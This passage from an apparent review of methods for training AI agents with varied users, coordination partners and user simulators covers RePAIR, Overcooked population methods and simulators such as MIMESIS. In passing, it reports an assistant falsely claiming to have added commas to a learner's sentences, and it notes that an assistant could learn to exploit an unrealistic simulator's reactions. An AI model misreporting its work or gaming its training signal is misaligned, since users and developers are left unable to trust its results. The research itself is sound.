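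Personal content sometimes leads agents to choose the wrong item. In one case, the agent had to find a named post but opened another with a similar title instead of scrolling further. In another, the right video was already on the screen, but the agent chose a different one from the same list. Across six agents, the success rate for individual steps was about 12 percentage points lower on screens with personal content than on screens that look the same for everyone. Personalisation may not explain all of that difference, because the shared screens mostly require pressing a standard button, while the personal ones require finding an item in a list.

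### Comparing rollouts from two users

The researchers then trained one agent, built on the model Qwen3-VL-8B. It first learned from 477 demonstrations of successful tasks on the phones of eight training users. Next, they trained it with RePAIR, a version of GRPO that compares the agent's results across users.

For each task, RePAIR takes two training users and runs the agent twice on each one's phone, which gives a group of four rollouts. It divides the task into subgoals, such as opening the list of saved posts and then opening the right post, and considers only the subgoals that involve personal content. For each of these subgoals, a rollout earns 1 if it achieves the subgoal and 0 if it does not. As in GRPO, RePAIR subtracts the mean of the four rewards and divides by their standard deviation, which gives rollout $j$ a normalised reward $z_{jk}$ for subgoal $k$. The advantage is the average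 over the task's $K$ subgoals with personal content:

$$A_j = \frac{z_{j1} + z_{j2} + \dots + z_{jK}}{K}.$$

If all four rewards for a subgoal are equal, its normalised rewards are 0.

Park and colleagues illustrate this with two subgoals. Rollouts 1 and 2 come from the first user, and rollouts 3 and 4 from the second.

| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward, subgoal 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
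| **Reward, subgoal 2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Normalised, subgoal 1** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Normalised, subgoal 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Advantage** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Ordinary GRPO would put each user's rollouts in a separate group. Both of the first user's rollouts achieved subgoal 1 and neither of the second user's did, so the rewards within each group would be equal and the agent would learn nothing. Combining the users lets it learn from the difference between them.

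The combination also gives up a benefit of ordinary GRPO, which removes differences in difficulty by comparing rollouts only within one user. If the target is near the top of the first user's list and far down the second's, RePAIR reinforces what the agent did on the easier phone and discourages what it did on the harder one, even if its actions there were mostly sensible. (Other ways of calculating the advantage deal with this differently.)

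On the phones of ten users who had no part in the training, RePAIR improved every measure:

| | Before RePAIR | After RePAIR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks completed** | 55.1% | 64.5% | 9.4 |
| **Tasks completed for all ten users** | 20.0% | 27.5% | 7.5 |
| **Subgoals with personal content** | 71.9% | 77.7% | 5.9 |
| **Other subgoals** | 92.3% | 94.3% | 2.0 |

The largest improvement in subgoals was on screens with personal content, which the training targeted. The share of tasks completed for everyone rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 9 more of the 120 tasks.

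The ten test users influenced the choice of training tasks. RePAIR used 31 of the 120 tasks, which the researchers chose because five untrained agents had each completed them for some of these users and failed for others. The agent never trained on the test users' phones, but a fresh set of users might show a smaller gain. Park and colleagues call the study exploratory for this reason. Training and testing also used the same tasks, so the experiment tests the agent with new users but not on new tasks.

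### From one training user to eight

Park and colleagues repeated the training with one, two, five and eight users. They collected 124 rollouts per iteration regardless of the number of users, so more users meant fewer rollouts per user. Training with eight users instead of one raised the success rate with new users by 8.6 points after five iterations and by 9.7 after ten.

The agent trained with eight users scored 64.5% after five iterations, which implies a score of about 55.9% for the agent trained with one user. Both presumably started at 55.1%, so the one-user agent gained less than a percentage point. After ten iterations, or 1,240 rollouts, it scored about 56.6%, still well below what the eight-user agent achieved with half as many rollouts. As the bounds suggest, more rollouts with the same user did not make up for having fewer users.

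The effect of the additional iterations varied with the size of the pool:

| Training users | Average rollouts per user after ten iterations | Change in success from five to ten iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 620 | −2.3 |
| 5 | 248 | −2.4 |
| 8 | 155 | +1.8 |

Park and colleagues conclude that longer training helps only with a broad set of users. The losses with two and five users and the gain with eight fit that conclusion, but the result for one user does not. If repetition with too few users were the problem, the score of the agent trained on one user should have fallen the most, but it rose slightly.

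Chance could explain all four changes. Each score comes from 1,200 attempts, 120 tasks for each of ten users. Even if the attempts were independent, a success rate of around 60% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. They are not independent, because they share ten users and 30 basic tasks. A change of 2.3 points amounts to only 28 attempts, whereas the advantage of eight users over one is about 103, which is much harder to attribute to noise in the test.

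It is less clear that the number of users caused that advantage. The experiment used one fixed pool of each size, so the score for a pool of one depends on who that user was, and another person's phone might have taught the agent more. The comparison across users also disappears with a single user, because all four rollouts in a group then come from the same phone. Going from one user to two therefore changes the training signal as well as the variety of the content. Comparing pools of two and eight would avoid this second problem. Drawing several pools of each size and testing every agent with the same new users would show how much the choice of people matters. (Choosing users deliberately for their variety is a separate question.)

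These results come from one base model with 8 billion parameters, and RePAIR adjusted only an add-on of about 15 million. The model was also trained on demonstrations from all eight training users before reinforcement learning began, so even the agent that then trained with only one user had probably learned something from the other seven. A different model, or one without that earlier training, might need more or fewer users.

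### From hundreds of users to thousands

Some experiments on other kinds of training use far more than eight users. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, varied the number from 500 to 4,000 when testing whether a language model can use the way a person writes to infer how they like to be answered.

Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their messages, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden preference for a kind of answer, such as persuasive ones. The researchers link traits to preferences at random and redraw the links for each repetition. A model therefore has to learn the links from the training users and then recognise the traits in new users. It cannot succeed by assuming that enthusiastic people want enthusiastic answers.

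The researchers compared three approaches:

- **Routing** trains a small classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from their earlier messages, then adds a matching instruction to the prompt.
- **Retrieval** finds the three most similar training users and shows the language model which answers they preferred, or a summary of their preferences. It involves no training of the language model.
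- **Prompt optimisation** trains a component that converts the user's messages into an extra input for the language model, together with a small add-on to the model itself.

None of them uses reinforcement learning through interaction. The classifier learns from labelled examples, and prompt optimisation uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

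In tests on 1,000 users, routing benefited most from additional training users. Its improvement over unpersonalised answers in matching users' preferences rose from 0.38 with 500 training users to 1.11 with 4,000. An ideal router that always knew the user's strongest preference would have gained 1.93. Retrieval's gain rose only from 0.17 to 0.22 when it showed examples and from 0.16 to 0.26 when it used summaries. The researchers did not include prompt optimisation in this comparison. In their main experiment with a smaller language model, it brought no benefit even with 4,000 users.

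Adding users in this experiment added no new preferences, because each user has one of ten traits or its opposite, making only 20 types. There are about 25 users of each type in a set of 500 and about 200 in a set of 4,000. The classifier improved because it saw more examples of how each type writes. In the phone experiment, every additional user brought different content, and the agent started with very few users. The two results therefore concern different benefits of a larger training set: practice in recognising familiar types and exposure to unfamiliar ones.

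With 4,000 training users, routing's advantage also rose from 1.11 to 1.50 when the classifier received four of each new user's earlier conversations instead of two. This gain of 0.39 is more than half the gain from the eightfold increase in training users.

The benefit of more users can also level off much earlier. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) presents a system that learns to describe people from records of their behaviour. Its descriptions improved noticeably as the number of training users rose from 100 to 300 to 500, but only marginally from 500 to 1,000, so the researchers used 500 in their main experiments. Routing was still improving at 4,000 users, and nobody has tested RePAIR with more than eight. A developer who wants to know whether more users would help has to measure how their own agent's performance changes with the number of users,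 while keeping the total number of rollouts constant.

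## Training with more varied and more difficult partners

Extra training users help only if they differ from one another. The design effect applies to similar users as well as to repeated conversations with one user. If the agent's scores with any two of twenty users have a correlation of 0.9, the average score provides only as much information about the population as scores from 1.1 independent users, compared with 6.9 if the correlation is 0.1.

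*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) showed the effect in a two-player cooking game. Each agent trained with a pool of eight partners, which ranged from eight copies of one partner to eight distinct partners. Every agent trained with one or two distinct partners scored about zero with at least one new partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst new partner rose to as much as 39. The average score over all new partners levelled off after four distinct training partners.

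Researchers who study cooperative games call this problem zero-shot coordination. The agent must work with a partner it has not trained with, and this partner takes the place of the user. They have spent years looking for sets of training partners that prepare an agent for new ones.

### Overcooked and agents trained with their own copies

Most of this work uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a test of coordination. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The cooks have to divide these jobs and keep out of each other's way.

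The obvious training method was self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. Agents trained this way had already beaten human experts at Go. Carroll and colleagues explain why success in competition need not carry over to cooperation. An agent benefits when its opponent makes a mistake, but a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the agent did not expect it. In their example, the agent chooses a branch that gives a reward of 8 if the partner also chooses well. The partner chooses badly, and both receive 1, the worst possible result.

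Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with a model that imitated human play. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept going round in one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the person gave way. In a study with 60 people, an agent trained with an imitation of human players scored significantly higher than the self-play agents.

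Carroll and colleagues also trained a population of agents with one another, but these agents had the same trouble with people. The procedure regularly replaced the worst agents with altered copies of the best, which probably left little variety in the population.

### Partners at different stages of training

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built a more varied set of partners with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting values, hoping that each would develop its own habits. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to maximise its average score with the 96 saved versions. These partners no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

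The unskilled partners turned out to be essential. These are the average numbers of soups delivered per game:

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three stages | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In a study with 114 people, the full method outscored self-play and even an agent trained with an imitation of human players. Participants also preferred the full method.

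Training self-play agents from different starting values does not guarantee that they will have different habits. Teiletche and colleagues trained sets of four self-play agents for a game where two players must meet at one of four landmarks. On average, the four agents in a set favoured only 2.8 different landmarks, and in one set all four chose the same one. Using saved earlier versions of such agents as training partners adds less skilled partners with the same habits.

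### A bonus for acting differently

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward the partners directly for differing. Let $\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s)$ be the average of the $n$ partners' action probabilities in state $s$. The population trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\bar\pi) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a) \ln \bar\pi(a),$$

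where $R$ is the game's reward and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is high when the partners, taken together, spread their choices over many actions.

Partners can earn this bonus without differing from each other. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, the average is 50% each way and the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Two partners that both choose left or right with equal probability at every step produce the same average and earn the same bonus, although they are identical and have no habit an agent could adapt to. Zhao and colleagues describe some behaviour of this kind in their trained partners, such as throwing an onion into a random spot.

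The method also makes the agent practise more with difficult partners. An agent that maximises its average score can do well by exploiting easy partners and neglecting the rest. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the partners from easiest to hardest and choose each with a probability proportional to its rank raised to a power $\beta$. With five partners and $\beta = 1$, the agent plays a third of its games with the hardest partner and a fifteenth with the easiest. When tested with an imitation of human play, the agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, although it had trained with half as many partners. It needed both the bonus and the ranking to reach its best score.

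*PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gets more variety from the same population by mixing partners. In each round of training, it averages the action probabilities of several partners of similar skill, using random weights, so the agent has a different partner each time. However, a mixture of a clockwise cook and an anticlockwise one may keep changing direction, which neither would do alone.

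More varied behaviour among training partners can even make the agent worse. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a search method that produced the most behaviourally diverse population in their Overcooked comparison, but the agent trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. A population that led the agent to form an implicit model of its partner helped more.

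### Partners that cannot work together

Two cooks may move differently and still divide the work in the same way. A better sign that they follow different conventions is that they fail when paired. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), builds a population on this principle, one partner at a time. Write $J(\pi, \pi')$ for the expected team score of two policies, and let $\pi_j$ be the existing partner with which the new partner $\pi$ works best. The new partner maximises

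$$J(\pi, \pi) - \lambda_1 J(\pi, \pi_j) + \lambda_2 J_{\text{mix}}(\pi, \pi_j).$$

The first two terms reward a partner that succeeds with its own copy and fails with $\pi_j$. On their own, they encourage sabotage. A partner could start every game with an arbitrary signal, such as two steps to the left, cooperate only if the other player returns it, and otherwise block the pot. Researchers call this a handshake. Such a partner scores very well on both terms, but an agent that trains with it learns nothing useful about people.

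The third term penalises sabotage. The new partner plays with $\pi_j$ until a random moment, when a copy of the new partner takes over from $\pi_j$. Only points scored after the switch count towards $J_{\text{mix}}$, so the partner has to play well even from positions where the handshake has failed. In a user study in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only method whose agent beat the average score of people paired with an expert human.

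### Adversarial search with GOAT

Mixed play discourages sabotage, but the second term still rewards a partner for failing with others. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, try to make sabotage impossible. Their method, GOAT, works as follows:

1. Record 100,000 games between agents from a maximum-entropy population.
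2. Train a generative model on the recordings. It turns a short list of numbers into a partner's behaviour, so changing the numbers changes the partner.
3. Freeze the model.
4. Let an adversary choose the numbers that cause the agent the most regret, while the agent trains with the resulting partners.

For partner $\pi_P$ and agent $\pi_C$,

$$\text{Regret} = J(\pi_P, \pi_P) - J(\pi_P, \pi_C).$$

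This is how much better the partner does with its own copy than with the agent. Three partners with invented scores show what the measure favours:

| Partner | Score with its copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Works well in an unfamiliar way | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Sabotages anyone who misses its handshake | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Chaudhary and colleagues used the same frozen model to test an adversary that only minimised the agent's score. It mostly selected low-scoring partners, including one that stood still in a corner, and the agent it trained did worse than the agent trained with GOAT.

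Selecting partners by regret excludes the idle partner but would favour the saboteur most. The frozen model excludes the saboteur because it has learned only from cooperative games. The model also limits the search, because the adversary is unlikely to find human habits that are absent from the recorded games.

Forty people played with GOAT and five other agents. In the harder of two kitchens, where cooks can use onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method, which samples partners from a similar model at random. In the other kitchen, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly.

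However, You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, found that training on the combinations of partner and kitchen with the lowest scores produced better agents than training on those with the highest regret. This held in all five test kitchens, where a simulated human was the partner. The training partners were earlier versions of the agent, and a program had checked that the cooks could reach everything in each kitchen. A low score was therefore probably less likely than in GOAT's search to come from a situation where no agent could do well.

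### PopGen and partners described in words

PopGen, Teiletche and colleagues' system, starts from descriptions of behaviour. A language model reads about the game and proposes many more playing styles than the researchers need, such as that of a cook who specialises in bringing onions to the pot. It then selects the best and writes each one as a program. A model that can interpret images watches the program play and judges whether its behaviour matches the description. If it does not match often enough, another model suggests corrections and the program is rewritten.

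PopGen produces more varied descriptions by generating the whole list together. When the researchers asked for 30 styles one at a time, without showing the model its earlier answers, the average distance between descriptions was 0.446, compared with 0.728 for PopGen. The extra variety came with lower rated quality, which fell from 14.45 to 12.74 out of 15.

Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with four PopGen partners in each of four games. They then tested each agent with four new partners that people had designed without language models. PopGen had the highest average score in every game, although its lead over CoMeDi in two of them was within the variation between training runs. These are the Overcooked scores:

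| Population | With training partners | With new partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 133.8 | 63.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 157.3 | 40.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 126.1 | 33.8 |
| CoMeDi | 313.0 | 86.3 |
| PopGen | 211.7 | 120.9 |

The self-play population has the smallest generalisation gap, about 70 points compared with 91 for PopGen, but PopGen's agent does nearly twice as well with new partners.

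PopGen's lead in Overcooked depends on one partner. Its agent scored 341 with a cook that fills the pot and starts it, but only 36, 53 and 53 with the other three. Without that first cook, PopGen averages 47 and CoMeDi 88. The older methods also started at a disadvantage. Fictitious Co-Play drew on four self-play agents instead of the original 32, and the self-play agents in this kitchen almost never served a soup, even with their own copies. I therefore put more weight on the experiment with copied partners than on this ranking. All the test partners were programs, and Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that a study with people is still needed.

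### Changing the partner and the kitchen together

An agent can also overfit to the kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, address both problems with Cross Environment Co-Play. They first train several self-play agents across automatically generated kitchens and save each one at early, middle and late stages. A new agent then trains with these frozen partners, again in generated kitchens. It also has to predict the next state of the game, and the researchers subtract its prediction error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, from its objective:

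$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\, \pi_P}\big[J(\pi_C, \pi_P; m)\big] - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}},$$

where $m$ is the kitchen and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has a reason to keep track of the partner.

The researchers first separated the effects of new goal positions and new partners in a simple game where both players must stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. An agent trained with moving goals and only copies of itself as partners coped with new positions but lost points with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as the Cross Environment Co-Play agent.

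In Overcooked, 73 people each played with six different agents in one of two kitchens. The Cross Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than the other five, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had not trained in the kitchen used for the test, although four of the other agents had.

More diverse partners do not seem to explain this success. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the action choices within each population differed. Their own partners scored 0.299, the lowest of four populations, and CoMeDi's scored highest at 0.429. The varied kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed much of the benefit, and removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agent's score with unfamiliar agents. Some populations also contained near-copies that an average would hide. In one kitchen, the two most similar partners in the maximum-entropy population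 differed by only 0.005.

### Users who want different things

Partners in these games differ in how they act, but they all earn points for the same soups. Users of a personalised assistant also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Partners trained to earn points make only onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. Adding more partners trained for the same points would probably not help, because they would have little reason to cook tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and does not teach an agent to infer preferences.

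A set of training users therefore needs variety in the reward $\mathcal{R}(s, a \mid u)$ as well as in the users' messages. A developer could adapt CoMeDi's idea to check for variety in the reward by giving an agent one user's preferences and testing it with another user. If the score stays high, the two users want much the same treatment, however different their biographies are. Training with both may still give the agent practice in recognising different ways of expressing a preference, but it does not teach the agent to serve a new preference.

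GOAT's regret needs a different baseline, since a user cannot be paired with a copy of themselves. One possibility is to compare the agent with an informed version that knows the user's hidden preferences:

$$\text{Regret}(u) = V(\pi_{\text{informed}}, u) - V(\pi, u).$$

Regret is near zero for a user whom even the informed agent cannot please, and high for a user who would be easy to serve after one good question. But it is also high for a user who conceals a preference and refuses to answer questions, which is the conversational equivalent of a handshake. An adversarial search would therefore need limits on how simulated users can behave, just as GOAT needs its frozen model.

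Choosing difficult users more often also has a drawback with GRPO, because the agent learns nothing from a user with whom every rollout fails. Ranking users by low scores alone would give these users the most rollouts. Users with whom the agent sometimes succeeds are more useful.

More difficult partners do not always help either. Training with unskilled partners more than doubled the Fictitious Co-Play agent's deliveries with models that imitate humans, but Bao and colleagues' shop assistants gained little or nothing from training with partly inaudible customers. One likely reason is that an unskilled cook leaves jobs for the agent to take over, whereas an assistant that misses a sentence may have no good action except to ask again.

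The amount of practice required is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion game steps, or about 12 million games, while Sun and colleagues trained their coding assistant on roughly 100,000 conversations. Conversations with a language model are far too slow and expensive to train on Zhang's scale, so the choice of users matters more.

PopGen proposes many descriptions together and then selects among them, which takes few enough resources to be practical to reuse. The resulting users still need to be checked in conversation, because they may not behave as described. Even after repeated corrections, PopGen's programs matched their descriptions in only about 66% of the games that the model judged.

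## Making simulated users behave like real people

Simulated users can differ widely from one another and still not behave like people, so an agent trained with them may do well with every held-out simulated user and poorly with real customers. Several research groups have therefore tried to make simulators more realistic. They judge a simulator by how well an agent trained with it does with unfamiliar simulators and, in some cases, with people.

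The problem predates language-model agents. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained restaurant-recommendation systems with two simulators. One followed handwritten rules and produced codes for requests such as "food: Spanish" instead of sentences. The other was a neural network trained on recorded conversations with people. It wrote sentences and changed its request if no restaurant matched. Systems trained with the rule-based simulator averaged a 99.5% success rate with it, but only 45.5% with the neural one. Systems trained with the neural simulator did better both in this cross-evaluation and in a test with real users. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, which tested six systems with each of six simulators.

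### One assistant and four training simulators

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, repeated this kind of test with language models. They trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, four times with GRPO. The rubric and the judges stayed the same, and only the simulator changed. All four simulators used the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

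- **Simple role-player:** The model receives a summary of what the user wants and an instruction to act as a human user. It writes every message, including the first.
- **Real openings:** The first message comes from a real conversation, and the role-player writes the rest.
- **Personas:** The role-player also starts from a real message, but it receives a randomly chosen description of how to behave. One persona is impatient and writes only a few words at a time, and another misspells about one word in five.
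- **Fine-tuned simulator:** The researchers trained the model to predict what people wrote next in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It too starts from a real first message.

Each conversation had at most five exchanges. Two language models then scored it from 0 to 10 on how well the assistant had served the user's goal, which the assistant could not see. In the persona condition, all rollouts in a GRPO group used the same persona.

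Suh and colleagues then tested every assistant with every simulator. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, based on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different models, which none of the assistants had trained with. These are the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with simple role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
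|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores highest in every row, including those for the three role-players it was not trained with.

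#### The corrected gap

The assistant trained with the simple role-player scored 88.5 with it and 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, a raw gap of 15.6 points. The untrained assistant's scores with the same two simulators already differed by 7.6 points. The corrected gap, which is the gain with the training simulator minus the gain with the new one, is

$$(88.5 - 68.5) - (72.9 - 60.9) = 20.0 - 12.0 = 8.0.$$

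Two-fifths of the improvement therefore failed to carry over.

Suh and colleagues warn that the rows of their table are not directly comparable. The judges give higher scores with cooperative role-players than with the fine-tuned simulator, which can be vague or withhold information. The corrected gaps are not directly comparable either, since a point may be easier to gain with one simulator than with another.

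Comparing assistants tested with the same simulator avoids the problem of different scales. When tested with the simple role-player, the assistant trained with it and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. On this second test, the first assistant's training produced a gain of 12.0 points, while the same algorithm produced a gain of 21.6 points when the assistant was trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Different scales alone would not explain that shortfall.

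The corrected gap also depends on which new simulator the researchers use:

| Trained with | Gain with its own simulator | Corrected gap, fine-tuned simulator | Corrected gap, second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-player | 20.0 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Real openings | 23.5 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Personas | 20.7 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 21.6 | – | −0.1 |

The gap is nearly four times as large with the second fine-tuned simulator as with the first, so a developer who had only the first might conclude that personas had almost closed it.

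### Personas, model size and longer conversations

The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations with real users. The assistant writes only the last reply, and a separate group of judges checks it against a list of about eleven requirements. The assistant trained with the simple role-player beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons. Real openings raised this to 59.9%, personas to 61.3% and the fine-tuned simulator to 68.4%. The ranking was the same for a smaller assistant with 1.5 billion parameters.

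Personas added little here. The assistant trained with them beat the one trained with real openings 51.0% of the time (±2.8 points). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the persona-trained one 58.5% of the time.

A larger simulator helped much more when it had learned from human messages. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. When Suh and colleagues replaced the original model in the role-player with personas with the newer Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the win rate went from 61.3% to 60.0% and 63.3% respectively. They suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts people's messages better.

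They report no significant benefit from a larger role-player, which slightly overstates the contrast. The only comparison between two role-players from the same model family favoured the larger one, 53.3% to 46.7%, a small benefit but just outside the 2.7-point margin of error.

In tests with the fine-tuned simulator, the difference between assistants also grew with conversation length. The assistant trained with that simulator and the one trained with the role-player that uses real openings both scored lower in longer conversations, but the role-player's assistant declined faster. Its training had not prepared it for awkward follow-up messages, and one poor reply can lead to an even less familiar situation. In tests with the role-player, both assistants' scores stayed roughly constant at any length. Part of the decline with the fine-tuned simulator may have another cause. That simulator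 often ends conversations itself, whereas role-players almost never do, so the conversations that continue may be the harder ones.

### Choices by 283 people

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants at once. Participants chose a topic they knew something about and had at least five exchanges. In each exchange, they saw two anonymous replies side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation then continued from that reply.

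| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simple role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with simple role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The first assistant had gained 20.0 points with its own simulator, yet people liked it no better than the model it started from. Participants often said the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gave more personal and natural replies, though some found them too long when they wanted something brief.

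Writing may especially favour the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, its advantage over the simple role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points of requirements met, and the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. However, the study's method may have hidden some of the difference, because both assistants continued from the reply that the participant preferred, so neither had to deal with the full consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

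Training with a prompted role-player can produce an agent that works better with real people. The coding assistant PPP was trained this way, and people rated it higher than its original model.

#### Using the recorded conversations directly

A developer with enough conversations to fine-tune a simulator could also train the assistant directly on those conversations. Suh and colleagues tried this by giving the assistant a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and scoring only its next reply. On WildBench, this assistant beat every assistant trained with a role-player. It was about level with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons against it.

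This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In full conversations with the five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from exposure to real messages, and a smaller part from practice in whole conversations. The researchers did not compare these two assistants in tests with people.

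The fine-tuned simulator learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its reactions may become unrealistic if the assistant starts writing replies unlike any in those recorded conversations. The assistant could then learn to exploit these reactions. One remedy Suh and colleagues propose is to start each rollout in the middle of a real conversation and simulate only a few turns. But very short rollouts would give the assistant little incentive to ask questions whose benefit comes later.

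### MIMESIS

The simulator that Suh and colleagues fine-tuned learned from open-ended chat, and they expect it to struggle with the long instructions that customer-service simulations require. Phan and colleagues trained a simulator, MIMESIS, for both kinds of conversation. It comes in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and its training has three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next human message from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of text.
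2. It then trains on 2,155 conversations in which people recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. From these, it learns to write a private thought before each message. The agent sees only the message.
3. It finally learns by reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. In one of them, it plays a customer who shows one of 13 realistic behaviours, such as judging an answer by a standard they never mentioned or adding requirements late in the conversation. In a third of the examples for this task, the customer has no special behaviour.

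The second stage reversed two effects of training on messages alone. That training had shortened the model's reasoning before an answer from a median of 540 words to 56, and lowered its accuracy on one test of simulation ability from 60.7 to 25.7. The finished simulator wrote a median of 583 words of reasoning and scored 63.0 on the test.

For the 13 behaviours, a judge scores each conversation on whether the behaviour appears ($e$), whether it comes at a suitable point ($p$), how natural the conversation is ($n$) and whether it fits the facts of the scenario ($c$). The reward is

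$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}.$$

Phan and colleagues halve the simulator's reward if it describes the behaviour instead of acting it out. At first, the 9-billion-parameter version did this in 41% of conversations, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". The reward formula gives little weight to the facts of the scenario, so a simulator with perfect marks for everything else would still score 0.9 if its conversation did not fit the scenario at all. The researchers acknowledge that a high reward does not guarantee a valid scenario.

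#### Realistic mistakes and exaggerated traits

Real users sometimes accept bad answers. In one recorded conversation, an assistant told an English learner that it had added missing commas to two sentences, but it had not. The learner thanked it and moved on. MIMESIS also accepted the claim, while simulators built on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all pointed out the error. An agent trained with those simulators would get corrections that this learner never gave.

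MIMESIS can also exaggerate a trait. In another example, a customer who disliked sharing personal information wanted to exchange a desk lamp. The real person asked why the shop needed a name and postcode, then provided them. The customers simulated by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details as soon as the agent asked. The customer simulated by the larger version of MIMESIS kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.

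Overall, MIMESIS came closer than the commercial models to reproducing how often an agent succeeds with real customers. The average difference between success rates with simulated and real users, across tasks grouped by difficulty, was 0.069 for the larger version of MIMESIS and 0.188 for GPT-5.5. A language-model judge could still tell MIMESIS conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

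#### Nine unfamiliar simulators

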